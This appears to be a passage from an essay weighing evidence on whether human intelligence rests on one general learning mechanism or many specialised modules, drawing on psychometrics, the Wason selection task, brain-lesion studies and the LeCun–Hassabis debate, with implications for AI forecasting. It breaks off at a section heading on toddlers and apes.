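Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, and a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. That factor would not need a single underlying cause, because the parts of a lake support one another. Mental abilities may also support one another. For example, a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, which then make memory more efficient.

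The model borrows an equation from ecology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

Here *x_i* is a person's level on one skill, *a_i* is how fast it grows, and *K_i* is the limit it would reach alone. *M_ij* is how much skill *j* helps skill *i*, and the sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when:

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

Each skill therefore ends up at its own limit plus a small fraction of every other skill.

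In the main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each have 16 skills, and their limits on those skills vary independently. When the skills don't help each other, the correlations between them are close to zero. When every *M_ij* is 0.05, the correlations rise to about 0.5 and a single general factor fits the data well. Such weak links have a large effect because they add up across skills. Solving the equations shows that raising one person's limit on a single skill by 1 unit raises that skill by 1.14 units and each of the other 15 by 0.19, so the other skills together gain more than the original one.

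In this model, two people can reach the same high *g* from different starting points, such as an unusually good memory or a gift for language. Researchers looking for the biological basis of *g* would then find many small contributions and no single source. The model can also produce the layers of ability. When van der Maas and colleagues made the links stronger within four groups of skills than between them, they obtained four broad abilities with a general factor on top.

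The most direct evidence comes from testing the same people more than once. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor or one based on the older theory that reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same two-way pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

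This is better evidence than a good fit to a single round of test scores, because it tracks change over time and the rival models could have fit better. But it covers only two abilities, and nobody randomly assigned people to learn more words. Mutualism could be real and still explain only part of *g*. The explanations are also compatible, since a shared biological resource could affect every skill while tests overlap and skills help each other grow.

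### From differences to design

*g* describes differences between people, as Borsboom and Dolan stressed, so even if researchers agreed on its cause, they would learn little about how a mind is built. Features that everyone has in the same form don't contribute to those differences.

If every human had an identical general learning mechanism that contributed 90 points to every test score, and smaller abilities that vary between people added up to 10 more, the shared mechanism would produce most of each score but would not show up in *g*. This is because subtracting 90 from every score leaves every correlation unchanged. The same would be true of a hundred specialised mechanisms that everyone had in identical form. When *g* accounts for half the variance in test scores, it accounts for half of the differences between people, not half of the thinking each person does.

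The size of the factor also depends on who takes the tests. A population of identical people would have no *g*, however intelligent they were. In the raw class lists from the preparatory school Spearman studied, a boy's rank had a correlation of 0.76 with his age. Older boys knew more in every subject, so a common factor taken from those lists would partly have measured age. Spearman noticed this and removed the effect of age.

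Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky in *Debating Yudkowsky* relies on the same gap. As already mentioned, clever people marrying each other could link abilities that have separate origins. If people who are good with numbers tend to have children with people who are good with words, their children will often inherit both advantages. Hanson also suggested that abilities might complement one another, which is close to mutualism, or that some resource in brain chemistry might affect every part of the brain.

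The brain-chemistry explanation is the most revealing for AI because, under it, *g* has a single cause. If Jensen was right that this cause is mostly processing speed, clever people run much the same program as everyone else, only faster. An AI builder could learn from this that speed helps, but not whether the program is simple or whether one insight would be enough to write it. The single-core forecast depends on there being a general mechanism that builders can discover, and a general resource such as speed would not be such a mechanism.

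A defender of the single-core view can answer Hanson by asking how one influence could affect so many abilities. If the mind were made of separate parts, each with its own genes and brain region, people who were good at one thing would not usually be good at others. The tests that correlate most strongly with *g* also tend to involve reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where specialised knowledge should help least. Burkart and colleagues note that some researchers treat fluid reasoning and *g* as the same thing. Even process overlap theory, in which there is no general ability, includes executive processes that people use for almost every kind of problem.

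This is a fair argument against a mind made only of isolated parts. It supports the existence of some general-purpose machinery, which most versions of the many-tools view could accept. It does not support the stronger claim that one mechanism produces most of our intelligence, because several general processes would fit the evidence equally well. Mutualism is a problem even for the weaker conclusion, since skills that start out separate can come to correlate if improving one helps improve another. Defenders of a single general mechanism may do better to stop using *g* as evidence. If the cortex runs one learning algorithm that everybody shares, as Byrnes believes, correlations between test scores would not reveal it, because they reflect differences between people.

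### General factors in other animals

Researchers have also looked for *g* in animals by giving each individual several problems and checking whether some do better on all of them. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, note that in mice and some birds, performance correlates positively across tests and the first component of the scores resembles human *g*. They designed a set of tests to look for the same pattern in pigeons. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor reflects flexible reasoning, and have so far done this much more in rodents than in primates.

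The standard for finding *g* in animals is fairly low. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers usually apply the label *g* to a single factor that accounts for more than 30% of the variance. By the formula above, five tests reach 30% with an average correlation of only 0.125, whereas reaching 50% takes 0.375. A narrow set of tests can also meet the standard. When one group of animals learned to choose between pairs of colours and then relearned the choices in reverse, a single factor accounted for 36% of the variance. All of these tasks required the animals to form associations, so the factor may be only a skill at forming them.

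In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that principal components and similar methods can produce spurious results when misapplied. They recommend modelling the relationships between separate abilities directly. In a case study with data on how the animals were related, this approach revealed genetic links that a single summary factor would have hidden.

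Unreliable measurement creates the opposite risk, that researchers will miss a real general factor. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018) reports that the average repeatability of animals' performance lies between 0.15 and 0.28. Repeatability is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals rather than temporary states such as hunger or distraction. If two measures each have a repeatability of 0.2, they should correlate at only about 0.2 even when they measure the same ability. Averaging over many trials helps, but weak correlations in animals remain hard to interpret.

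Critics of Burkart and colleagues went further and questioned what even a clear positive manifold would prove. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make much the same objection to animal *g* that Borsboom and Dolan made to human *g*, and extend it to conclusions about how minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

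If mice do have a general factor, it is harder to use *g* to explain human dominance. Some mice would be better than others at the problems mice face in general, but no mouse can do algebra, so the difference between the two species must lie in something other than having a *g*. A single-core theorist can reply that mice and humans share an old, general learning mechanism, and that humans have much more of it. That is a claim about how species differ, so researchers have to test it by comparing brains and behaviour across species.

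## The case that the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms

The modern many-tools view grew out of a theory that covered only part of the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised mechanisms, which he called modules, but that thinking does not. Evolutionary psychologists later extended the idea to reasoning, planning and choice. If they are right, there may be no general mechanism of thought for AI builders to discover. But to do so they had to loosen the meaning of "module", and some of the looser meanings have little bearing on AI.

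### What counts as a module

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor concluded that the visual system cannot use what the rest of the mind knows, a property he called informational encapsulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), this was the most important of nine features he thought typical of modules. Others included speed, automatic operation and a fixed place in the brain.

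Fodor thought reasoning could not work this way, because a person deciding what to believe may need to draw on anything they know. He took science as his model, where a fact about plants might settle a question about stars if somebody saw the connection. A mechanism cut off from most of a person's knowledge would miss such connections. His theory therefore combines many tools for perception with a much more general system for thinking.

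Cosmides and Tooby disagreed, arguing that reasoning also relies on many procedures that evolved for particular problems of hunter-gatherer life, such as choosing food or avoiding predators. This view became known as massive modularity. In *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) still allow for a few general methods of reasoning. Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist, suggested that the mind might be entirely modular.

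The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, described the mind as massively "but by no means wholly" modular. In a later book he dropped the requirement that modules be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, along with most of the other requirements. A module only had to be separable from the rest of the mind and work in ways that other systems could not inspect.

In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban instead define a module by its function. They compare a module to an internet search engine, which can draw on the whole web but does one specialised job. Under this definition, a reasoning module can use much of what a person knows, so Fodor's objection no longer applies.

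Under the broader definition, Barrett and Kurzban count even working memory as a set of modules, because each of its parts needs information in a particular format. By that standard, a single learning algorithm running throughout the cortex might be a module too. The many-tools forecast depends on the stronger claim that the mechanisms are numerous, differ from one another and are each useful for only a narrow range of problems.

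In 2022 the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that the dispute rested on a misunderstanding, because one side used "modular" to mean specialised in function and the other used it to mean encapsulated. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity also expect a module to handle a particular subject matter. If so, the two sides do disagree about how much of the mind consists of such modules.

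### Why evolution might favour specialists

One argument for massive modularity is that different problems need different solutions. Someone who forgets to wear a gas mask is in as much danger as someone who leaves it off deliberately, but someone who forgets to return a favour is probably not a cheat. A mind that treated both mistakes alike would get one of them wrong. Natural selection should therefore favour a separate mechanism for each important problem.

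The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a general problem-solver with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. In that case the mind's content would be specialised, but its architecture could still be general.

Another argument concerns the number of possibilities that a general reasoner would have to consider. Suppose a person has 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps. The number of possible plans is:

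20^10 ≈ 10 trillion

Barrett and Kurzban argue that specialised mechanisms avoid a combinatorial explosion of possible plans because they already contain information about the problem. If that information narrows the choice to 2 sensible actions at each of 10 steps, only 2^10, or 1,024, plans remain.

This shows that no mind can examine everything, but a general mechanism doesn't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it could have access to all of a person's knowledge and still look at only a small part of it. Chess programs skip most lines of play with a shortcut that works in any position. AlphaGo Zero learned for itself which moves were worth considering.

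Carruthers added an evolutionary argument. Natural selection makes small changes to what already exists. If every part of a complex mind depended on every other, nearly any improvement would break something, so the parts must be fairly independent. But evolution can't always change parts separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the process that gives the body two matching sides. The growth of different brain regions may also be linked, in which case selection for one ability would alter others.

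These arguments make some specialisation likely, but they don't establish how much there is or rule out a powerful general learner alongside the specialised mechanisms. Experiments on reasoning have therefore been especially important to the case.

### Catching cheats

The best-known experiments use the Wason selection task, the four-card puzzle that Yudkowsky took as evidence of how badly people reason. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that about 10% of people choose the right cards in the standard version.

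Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested whether people do better when breaking the rule would mean cheating. She used strange rules, such as one that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo, so that nobody could rely on experience. In one story, cassava root was a rationed treat that men had to earn by getting a tattoo. In another, the rule merely described what men ate, and men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them.

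In the first experiment, 24 Harvard students each solved four puzzles. They chose the right cards 75% of the time when an unfamiliar rule was a social bargain, but 21% of the time when it was a description. With a familiar rule about transport they were right 46% of the time, so experience helped less than looking for cheats. When another 24 students considered a private deal instead of a tribal law, the figures for the unfamiliar rules were 71% and 25%.

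Cosmides then swapped the two halves of the rule. This changes which cards could break it, but leaves the signs of cheating the same.

| Rule | Cards that could break it | Cards that could reveal a cheat | Students choosing the cheat cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo | Eats cassava; no tattoo | Eats cassava; no tattoo | 75% |
| If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root | Has tattoo; does not eat cassava | Eats cassava; no tattoo | 67% |

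The percentages include students who saw a matching rule about antelope meat. Of the 48 students who considered a reversed bargain, whether framed as a law or a private deal, only one gave the logically correct answer. The social story had made people look for cheats, even when the puzzle required something else, and had not made them more logical.

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought instead that people learn a general way of reasoning about permission, which applies whenever someone must meet a condition before doing something. In one of their experiments, 61% of people solved an abstract permission problem, compared with 19% who solved one about a rule for letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission problem restated its rule in plainer words.

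Cosmides and colleagues later tested the permission theory more directly. They invented a tribal law that required people to tie a piece of red rock around one ankle before doing something, and gave each of three versions to 25 students. When the law was about going out at night, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% when it was about staying home and 44% when it was about taking out the rubbish. All three laws grant permission, but only going out is much of a benefit to a student.

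Another experiment kept the rule the same and varied why volunteers might have broken it. The rule was that only residents of a certain town could attend its excellent school, and the volunteers had sorted the applications. When the volunteers might have been cheating for their own children, 68% of people chose the right cards, compared with 45% when the volunteers wanted to cause chaos and 27% when they were absent-minded. A further experiment varied whether the volunteers could benefit, whether they meant to break the rule and whether they could easily do so. The success rate was 64% when all three conditions held, 46% when two did and 26% when one or none did.

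Theories that depend only on the wording of the rule cannot easily explain these results. A general reasoner could still produce them by using the story to work out where violations are likely. People who hear that the volunteers are honest but forgetful may see less reason to check carefully. Although Sperber supports massive modularity, he and others proposed a more general explanation, in which people choose the cards that seem relevant to the rule as they understand it. In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and Girotto question whether the puzzle measures the supposed mechanism at all.

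Brain injuries could provide stronger evidence if they damaged only the ability to spot cheats. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about bargains while sparing reasoning about safety rules. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients with such damage also have other social difficulties. The damage might therefore affect a social ability that is still specialised but much broader than cheat detection.

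Even a specific skill need not be innate. Cosmides and colleagues report that children of three or four can already detect cheats, and that the effect appears among the Shiwiar people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. That fits an evolved mechanism, but children everywhere also get early practice with sharing and fairness. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that language models also reason better about some subjects than others, including on Wason's puzzle. These models did not evolve to catch cheats, so learning must be able to produce at least some of these effects. However, the models learned from human writing and may have picked up habits of reasoning that are innate in people.

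### How information reaches the right module

Fodor raised a more basic problem for a mind made entirely of modules. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something has to tell the shapes apart and send each to the right module. That mechanism must accept both shapes, so it is more general than either module. If it consists of narrower modules, they too need something to sort their inputs, and the same problem arises again.

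Barrett and Kurzban answer by comparing modules to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in the body. Many enzymes float in the same fluid, and each acts only on molecules that fit its shape, so nothing has to direct molecules to the right enzyme. Modules could similarly draw on a shared pool of information, with each responding only to what matched its template.

The comparison shows that a mind could work without a central system to sort its inputs. It works less well when the important feature is hard to recognise. A molecule already has its shape, but nothing in the sound or appearance of the words "going out at night" marks the activity as a benefit. The students in the red-rock experiment had to know something about student life to see it as a benefit. So a cheat-detecting module may need help from general knowledge before it can start.

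Massive modularity also has difficulty explaining how people combine ideas from different subjects. Carruthers suggested that they do this through language, since a single sentence can join thoughts about colour, distance and another person's motives. This is plausible, but it gives language much of the general role that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Chess, physics and learned mechanisms

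People also do many things that their ancestors never did, such as playing chess and driving cars. These abilities seem hard to explain if the mind is a collection of mechanisms shaped by ancient problems.

Barrett and Kurzban reply with Sperber's distinction between the class of things a mechanism evolved to handle and the things it responds to, which include anything with the right features. Driving might use systems that evolved for avoiding collisions, and chess might use systems for predicting other people's actions. Combining old parts can also produce something new. The immune system defeats germs that no ancestor encountered by making a huge variety of receptors from a limited set of parts.

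Physics is harder to explain this way. As Cosmides and colleagues themselves say, the Earth feels still and objects feel solid, yet scientists eventually rejected both impressions. They did so using measurements and mathematics. A defender of modules can reply that this took many people several centuries and relied on inventions such as writing. That helps explain how physics as a whole developed, but not how an individual student learns quantum mechanics in a few years.

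The psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains new skills differently. In Heyes (2019), *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, and the book it summarises, she argues that culture builds many of the mechanisms that set humans apart, including imitation and the ability to understand other people's thoughts. She uses reading as her model. Writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved a reading mechanism, yet practised readers recognise words quickly and automatically, helped by a brain area that becomes specialised for the task. On this view, babies inherit powerful general learning abilities and some useful biases, such as an interest in faces, and acquire the specialised mechanisms from other people.

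Critics accused Heyes of using evidence selectively. They pointed to twin studies that suggest genes affect imitation and mindreading, and warned against drawing conclusions from brain scans of readers. Genes and culture could both contribute, and the balance may differ between abilities. Even perception seems to depend partly on upbringing. Adults in some hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion.

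This dispute matters for AI because the answer affects what engineers have to discover. If thousands of mechanisms are innate, each may contain a solution that took a long time to evolve and that engineers would have to rediscover. If people learn most of them, engineers might need only a good learning procedure and the right experience to train it on.

### Tooby's iron law

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argued that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it "stupid about others". He concluded that nobody would find a master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence would not appear just because computers became powerful enough. AI developers would have to combine many narrow programs, each very good in its own field but useless outside it.

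Tooby thought that combining the mind's specialised programs would itself be a hard engineering problem. The programs might store information in incompatible ways, and the system would need some way to determine when to rely on each one. He had experienced this difficulty halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where his fear of falling made it harder to climb to safety.

Trade-offs like this are common, but Tooby offers no proof that they always occur. Some skills help one another, as Kievit and colleagues found for vocabulary and reasoning in young people. Tooby's claim about computing power has also held up poorly, because AI companies have since produced systems with a wide range of abilities by training one general kind of network with much more data and computing power. However, that data came from people, whose minds may contain all the specialised mechanisms he described.

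The psychologist Steven Pinker, another defender of the modular mind, made a similar argument to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Machines can fly, lift heavy loads and detect X-rays, but no single power lies behind all three, and he saw no more reason to expect a single power behind all kinds of thinking. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about computers. Playing music, sending messages and doing sums must have seemed like unrelated jobs, yet one kind of machine now does them all. His example shows that a long list of abilities is poor evidence that each needs its own device, but it doesn't show that the abilities are easy to produce, since programmers had to write the software for each job.

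### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers took up the argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that humans are highly specialised and that their sense of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember or search through enough possible moves.

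Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean something that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models both came close to this. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

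LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant because real people have neither. Under real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing. LeCun and his co-authors argue that even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

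The chess example is about how well people perform, whereas Hassabis was talking about how many things they can learn. Someone who is mediocre at a thousand unrelated tasks is still very general. But his appeal to what is possible in principle is also weak. With enough memory, an old home computer could run any program a modern one can, but that doesn't make it intelligent, because the hard part is finding the right program. For forecasting AI, the useful question is whether one system could learn most human work in a practical amount of time, and we can't answer it from either argument.

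### How far the no-free-lunch theorem reaches

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A similar result holds for learning.

To see why, suppose a learner finds out whether each of two fruits is poisonous and has to guess about a third. Each fruit is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Whatever the learner has seen, two worlds remain, and the third fruit is poisonous in one of them. Every way of guessing is therefore right in 4 of the 8 worlds.

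This changes if some worlds are more likely than others. Suppose there is a 25% chance that all three fruits are safe and a 25% chance that all three are poisonous, while the other six worlds share the remaining 50% equally. If the first two fruits match, a learner can guess that the third will match them. If they differ, it can do no better than guess at random. This method is right two-thirds of the time, while one that guesses the opposite after a match is right only one-third of the time.

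The theorem therefore means that a learner needs some assumption about the world to succeed, but the assumption need not be narrow. The assumption that similar things tend to behave alike is useful for judging fruit, recognising faces and predicting the weather. A single learner with a few such broad assumptions could do well across a huge range of real problems, even though it would do no better than chance over all mathematically possible problems.

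The theorem also doesn't favour a collection of specialists over a single general learner. A thousand modules and whatever selects among them together count as one method, which would also be right in only 4 of the 8 equally likely worlds. Both designs can do better only because real problems share patterns. Cosmides and colleagues say that our ancestors' problems came from a few recurring families. This helps explain why specialised mechanisms would have been useful, but it also means that the theorem's condition that all problems count equally isn't met.

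The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts the theorem's practical consequence, that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He and LeCun disagree about how much, which is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with limited resources must divide them among its tasks, so a specialist should do better at its own task than a generalist. They conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that greatly advanced the prediction of protein structures by concentrating on that one problem. But dividing resources is less of a disadvantage when tasks have something in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can improve performance if the tasks share a structure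 and harm it if they conflict.

The paper proposes a new goal for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to do anything people do better than they can, as well as useful tasks they can't do, and researchers would judge it by how quickly it learned. This is close to what many others mean by a general learner, but the paper rejects the idea that one model or architecture will be enough. It predicts that fast learning will require a variety of models working together.

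Goldfeder and colleagues also accept the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein-folding system, though the system will still benefit from training only on proteins. If they are right, AI could become a large set of specialists without anyone having to make a separate discovery for each one.

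## What brains and apes show about a general core

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex learn in much the same way. The cortex is a thin sheet with about six layers of neurons, and narrow columns of connected cells repeat across it. He thought one region handles sight and another hearing mainly because they receive different signals. Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump starts from this idea.

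The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes further and proposes that people learn all their significant mental skills. In this view, evolution supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

### Rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence comes from ferrets, whose brains are still immature at birth. In newborn ferrets, researchers destroyed some of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end and cut the path that carries sound to the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the part of the thalamus that had lost its input from the ears, and this part passed their signals to the auditory cortex. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2000 that neurons there responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, although the neurons were arranged in a less orderly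 way than in a normal visual cortex.

The ferrets could also use these signals. In a companion experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light that only the normal half of the brain could process. When a light later appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. Their vision through this pathway was less sharp than a normal ferret's.

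Something similar happens in people without surgery. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Thaler and colleagues found in 2011 that these people process the echoes largely in brain regions that sighted people use for vision.

These results support the idea that the brain uses one learning procedure, at least across the senses. They provide little evidence about reasoning, since nobody has shown that a patch of visual cortex could learn to plan a journey. Finding line detectors in two regions of cortex also can't show that both run the same algorithm, because many different algorithms develop these detectors when trained on suitable images. The essay notes this fact but treats it as proof that the cortex uses one algorithm.

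### Room in the genome

Another argument for a general learner is that the genome is too small to describe an adult mind. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits of information, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons:

6 billion ÷ 100 trillion = 0.00006 bits per connection

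Even if the entire human genome described the brain, it would hold only one bit for every 17,000 connections. A worm with a few hundred neurons can inherit a plan for each connection, but humans must inherit rules for building large regions out of repeated parts. Experience then has to supply much of the detail.

This argument shows that people must learn most of what they know, but it leaves open how many specialised mechanisms help them do it. The genome has room for many compact ones. If 1% of it described innate skills, a thousand skills could have 7,500 bytes each, and programmers have written simple chess programs in less than that. Many spiders build a good web without ever having seen one.

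### Parts that differ

The cortex is also less uniform than Mountcastle's proposal may suggest. Anatomists have known for a century that it has distinct areas, which have nearly the same locations and functions in everyone. A general learner could develop this shared layout because the same nerves arrive at the same places in every brain. But the areas also differ in structure. The layer that receives most signals from the thalamus is thick in the visual cortex and almost absent in the motor cortex, which controls movement. These differences could be different settings of a single algorithm, but then an engineer who copied the algorithm would need to find the settings too.

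Below the cortex, the differences are much larger. Even *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* divides the brain into six main systems, of which the cortex is only one. The others include the hippocampus, which stores memories; the amygdala and related regions, which help assign value to things; and the basal ganglia, which the essay compares to a computer's central processor. The cerebellum, which specialises mainly in movement, contains most of the brain's neurons.

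Some abilities also appear very early. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns, and babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. The older babies may have learned this from watching objects, but newborns have had almost no time to learn about faces. The biological evidence better fits a powerful general learner that starts with help from specialised systems than one that starts with nothing.

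### A network for hard problems

An adult brain might also contain a general part. The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed a candidate, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes (towards the front and upper back of the brain) that he calls the multiple-demand network. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* reports that these regions become active together in a wide range of difficult tasks, including holding information in mind, resisting an automatic response and solving unfamiliar problems. Duncan thinks the regions select and assemble the steps of complex thought.

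Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Brain damage provides a better test. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) examined 80 patients and found that damage to the proposed regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not.

In the frontal lobes, however, the network lies beside regions that handle language, so an injury could easily affect both. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, returned to the same 80 patients to separate the two. They mapped the multiple-demand network by scanning 63 healthy people as they remembered four or eight positions on a grid. They mapped the language regions by scanning 220 people as they read sentences and lists of invented words. They then measured how much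 of each patient's damage fell within each map.

Most patients had not taken a suitable test before their injury, so the researchers estimated their earlier fluid intelligence from their age and the knowledge they still had. The table shows how the amount of damage correlated with two outcomes. A negative correlation means patients with more damage did worse.

| Damage to | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency, allowing for fluid intelligence |
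|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language regions | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. This two-way pattern is useful because, if damage to the multiple-demand network were more harmful in general, it would also have reduced fluency.

The effect is modest, though. A correlation of −0.30 means the amount of damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in patients' losses. The researchers also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, so their results can't show what happens when language damage is severe.

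In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) found a stronger correlation of −0.53 between damage to the network and IQ in 32 patients. Among the patients who were new to this research, it was −0.39. The patients also did more lifelike tasks, such as imagining they were applying for a hotel job and dividing nine minutes evenly among three sorting jobs, with the clock facing away. They did badly on these tasks, but neither their loss of fluid intelligence nor the damage to the network explained why, and patients who failed one task did not reliably fail the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that everyday tasks need many mental processes, so damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. If so, a general network may matter a great deal for puzzles but provide only part of what a person needs to hold down a job.

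### One network or several

In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) found a different result in a larger group of patients. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing figure to work out. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe solved 6.5, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with damage elsewhere 8.1. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage in the multiple-demand network predicted the scores.

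Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured damage. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of the network that each patient had lost, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used the share of the patient's injury that lay inside the network. If one patient has an injury of 10 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network, and another has an injury of 60 with half of it inside, the second has lost three times as much of the network. Yet the share is 100% for the first patient and only 50% for the second. Cipolotti and colleagues also compared patients with and without network damage, but the groups were very uneven, since only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had none. When they examined the network piece by piece, damage to one piece on the right side did predict lower scores. The two teams agree that some frontal regions matter far more than most of the brain, but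 not on how widely those regions extend.

Mole, Ruffle and colleagues then tested whether different kinds of reasoning depend on the same brain regions (*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, 2025). In 247 patients, they linked one right frontal network to analogy problems, logical deductions and the same kind of visual puzzle. This is good evidence for shared reasoning machinery, though in a smaller area than Duncan proposed.

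Brain scans suggest more division. Kean et al. (2026) found that the multiple-demand network was active when people worked out a hidden rule, but deduction relied on other regions. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* also describes a set of frontal areas that behaves differently from the multiple-demand network. Some of the conflict may arise because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

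There is also doubt about what the multiple-demand network does. Researchers usually identify it by comparing brain activity during hard and easy versions of a task, and *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes* points out that its activity might reflect difficulty or effort rather than a unified mechanism. Specialised regions can also be hard to define. *Distinct and shared neural resources* reports that areas active when people predict how objects will move are also active when they remember positions on a grid.

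All of this research is about the finished mind. It supports a limited unity, in which one or a few general reasoning systems work alongside many specialised ones. Differences in how well such systems work might also contribute to *g* among healthy people, but a study of brain injuries can't establish that.

### Reasoning without language

Language is another candidate for a general core, since people can use it to think about anything. Carruthers gave it this role, suggesting that sentences combine ideas from separate modules. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue against this kind of view on the grounds that language and thought can each survive damage to the other. Kean et al. found that people with severe aphasia and extensive damage to their language regions did as well as others on logic problems.

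Other patients have done much worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* used a card-sorting test in which people must work out the sorting rule themselves. Overall, 70% of the patients completed at least two of the six stages, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension completed more than one. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well.

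The successes are more informative than the failures. A person who fails might have damage beyond the language regions or might not have understood the task, but a person who reasons well with very little language shows that adults can reason without it. Children may still need language to develop some of these abilities. For adults, the evidence counts against both language as the core and a single mechanism for all thinking.

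### Toddlers and apes

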